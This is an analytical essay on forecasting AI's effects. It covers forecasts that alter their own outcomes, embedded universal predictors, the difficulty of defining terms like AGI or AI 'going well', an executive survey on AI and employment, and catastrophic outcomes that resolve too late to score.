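### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an official forecaster publishes the probability that software companies will lay off large numbers of programmers next year. If the published probability is above 50 per cent, the government pays companies to retrain the programmers instead. Suppose also that the true probability of mass layoffs is 80 per cent without the payments and 10 per cent with them.

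| Published probability | Government pays | True probability | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 80% | 2.69 bits |
| 50% | No | 80% | 1.00 bits |
| 51% | Yes | 10% | 1.02 bits |
| 80% | Yes | 10% | 2.12 bits |

No published number can be correct, because anything up to 50 per cent leaves the true risk at 80 per cent and anything higher lowers it to 10 per cent. A forecaster who wants the best expected score publishes 50 per cent, which leaves the programmers facing an 80 per cent risk. Publishing 51 per cent would worsen the expected score by 0.02 bits and lower the risk to 10 per cent.

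Putnam's recipe makes each outcome the opposite of the forecast. A government that acts on warnings does something fairly close to this, although the recipe looked far-fetched as a description of AI progress.

When people's response changes continuously with the public forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast is correct. Suppose the true probability would be 80 per cent if the forecast were zero, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough retraining to lower it by 0.6 points. A forecast of 50 per cent is then correct, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

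The forecaster could instead publish the probability of dismissals if the government does nothing. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that nobody can check this forecast if the government acts. If warnings repeatedly led the government to prevent dismissals, they would look like false alarms.

Other forecasts bring about what they predict. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that most software companies will stop hiring beginners within five years. If the published probability is above 50 per cent, students choose other subjects and companies plan to manage without beginners, so the true probability is 90 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or lower, the true probability is 20 per cent. Either 90 or 20 per cent would therefore be correct if published.

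We can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy. The 90 per cent forecast leads to the worse outcome for beginners, yet its expected log loss is lower (0.47 bits against 0.72) because 90 per cent is closer to certainty. Solomonoff described a starker case, in which one correct prediction was that many people would be hurt and another was that nobody would be. He proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines or having a person decide which prediction to publish. Both proposals in effect treat the choice of forecast as a policy decision, which seems right, but whoever makes it needs some authority beyond a good forecasting record.

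### A predictor inside the world it predicts

These examples are a problem for the theory of universal priors as well as for officials, because the convergence theorem requires that some program can calculate the true probabilities. If a society consults the exact prior and reacts to its forecasts, later events depend on numbers that no program can calculate, so the true process may not be in the mixture. With a bounded prior, the reaction is computable, but the program for it is normally too slow to be on the forecaster's list, as with Putnam's sequence.

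*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies the same difficulty among agents that predict one another. For example, two AI companies might each have a list of strategies that the other could follow. If the first company's best strategy is not on the second's list, the second adds it. This changes the second company's forecasts and therefore its own best strategy, perhaps to one missing from the first company's list. Adding strategies one at a time may never end. The companies need a list that already contains the best strategies of everyone who uses it.

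Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor with this property exists. Their Reflective Universal Inductor covers all computable worlds, and its predictions stay consistent even for worlds whose inhabitants use the same inductor. An agent that uses it predicts its own actions along with everything else, whereas the older theory treated the agent as outside the world.

This removes the contradiction from the theory, but it doesn't give a forecaster a usable method. By Putnam's argument, a predictor that learns every computable world can't itself be computable, and convergence is again guaranteed only in the long run. The proof also requires the other agents to be predictors of a particular kind, and governments and students aren't predictors of that kind. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents settle into an equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs. Where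 several equilibria are possible, as with the 90 and 20 per cent forecasts, that result alone isn't enough to predict which one a society will reach.

Another of their findings, perhaps more useful in practice, is that a universal prior gives more probability to worlds in which agents resemble each other, because a world with two similar decision-makers has a shorter description than one with two unrelated ones. If many companies take advice from the same language model, a company about to dismiss its junior staff on that advice has evidence that its rivals are about to do the same. A forecast that treated each company's decision as independent would underestimate the chance of mass dismissals.

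### Turning words into data

Before a program can predict whether "AI will go well", somebody has to decide which string of symbols would count as AI going well. Sempere notes that the answer depends on whether one compares the outcome with the best future humanity could have had or with extinction. His collaborator Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. "Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings. It has already begun by the broadest definition METR reports, which is any feedback from AI systems to AI research. According to METR, other people use the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

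A definition can take more bits than the forecast that uses it. Suppose a careful definition of "AI has gone well so far" runs to 600 characters, or 4,200 bits at seven bits each, and compression reduces it to 400 bits. The forecaster applies it once a year and records a single bit. A hypothesis that simulates society also needs those 400 bits to determine which answer to print. "Print 0 for ever" doesn't need them, which gives it a prior advantage of a factor of 2^400, or about 10^120. Even if the simulation gained a full bit on it every year, it would take 400 years to catch up.

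The forecaster can avoid this by giving the definition to the machine as background, so a program can refer to it in a few bits. But someone still has to write the definition, and forecasters who use different definitions are predicting different strings.

Sempere gives reasons to doubt that the share of work AI has automated is any easier to define. Someone who automates a restaurant will probably redesign the menu and service around the machines, so the new restaurant won't do the same work as the old one. Similarly, portable music players gave people another way to hear music rather than automating concert halls. He suggests combining several overlapping questions into an index, as the think tank CSET has done. An index depends less on any one definition, but it takes more work, and somebody has to choose the questions and their weights.

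### Has AI affected jobs?

A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives shows how much depends on how a question about AI is worded (Yotzov et al., summarised in Cunningham et al.). Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

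If productivity means output per worker, the expected rises of 0.8 per cent in output and 1.4 per cent in productivity imply a fall in employment of about 0.6 per cent, since 1.008/1.014 is 0.994. This is only a rough inference from averages.

| Meaning of "AI affects jobs" | Answer from the survey |
|---|---|
| Most executives report an effect at their firm | No |
| Some executives report an effect on productivity or employment | Yes, about one in ten |
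| Executives' expectations imply fewer jobs within three years | Yes, about 0.6 per cent fewer |
| AI has reduced total employment in the economy | Unknown |

A forecaster using the same survey would write a 0 for 2026 under the first definition and a 1 under the second. The last definition is probably closest to what people worry about, but the survey data aren't enough to tell whether it was met. An effect at one firm in ten could mean hiring or dismissals. If those firms employ a tenth of all workers and cut 5 per cent of their staff, total employment falls by 0.5 per cent before anyone finds another job. If they are large firms with 40 per cent of all workers, it falls by 2 per cent. Executives also can't report on jobs at companies that were never founded, or on new jobs that AI made possible elsewhere.

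A forecaster can pick one of these definitions and accurately predict the outcome it describes, but would be wrong to report the result as a forecast of whether AI will take people's jobs.

### Outcomes that come too late

Some questions about AI have definite answers that will arrive too late to help anyone. Sempere's examples include whether AI will permanently disempower humanity and whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 95 per cent of people.

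Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 2 per cent a year. After thirty years without one, a forecaster who said 2 per cent every year has a total log loss of 0.87 bits, while one who said 0.1 per cent has a loss of 0.04 bits, so the less accurate forecaster scores better. If the catastrophe comes in the next year, the first forecaster's total rises to 6.5 bits and the second's to 10, so the more accurate forecaster now scores better. The survivors of a pandemic can learn from this correction, but it is no use to anybody after a permanent loss of human control.

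Thirty years without a disaster are only weak evidence of safety, because the probability of such a run is 55 per cent even when the risk is 2 per cent a year. A universal prior's bound on total prediction loss would still hold if a disaster occurred.

Rewards for accuracy can also stop working. Sempere points out that anyone betting on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to bet that it won't, because the winnings would be worth little if it did.

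Forecasters can instead ask about nearer events, or ask what another group will say in a year's time about the distant event. The second kind of question resolves quickly, but the answer is only an opinion. The evidence on long-range forecasts of society is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), experts predicting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere says "isn't terrible". If 7.5 per cent of the events on a list happened, someone who gave every event a 7.5 per cent chance would get the same score without any skill at telling which were more likely.
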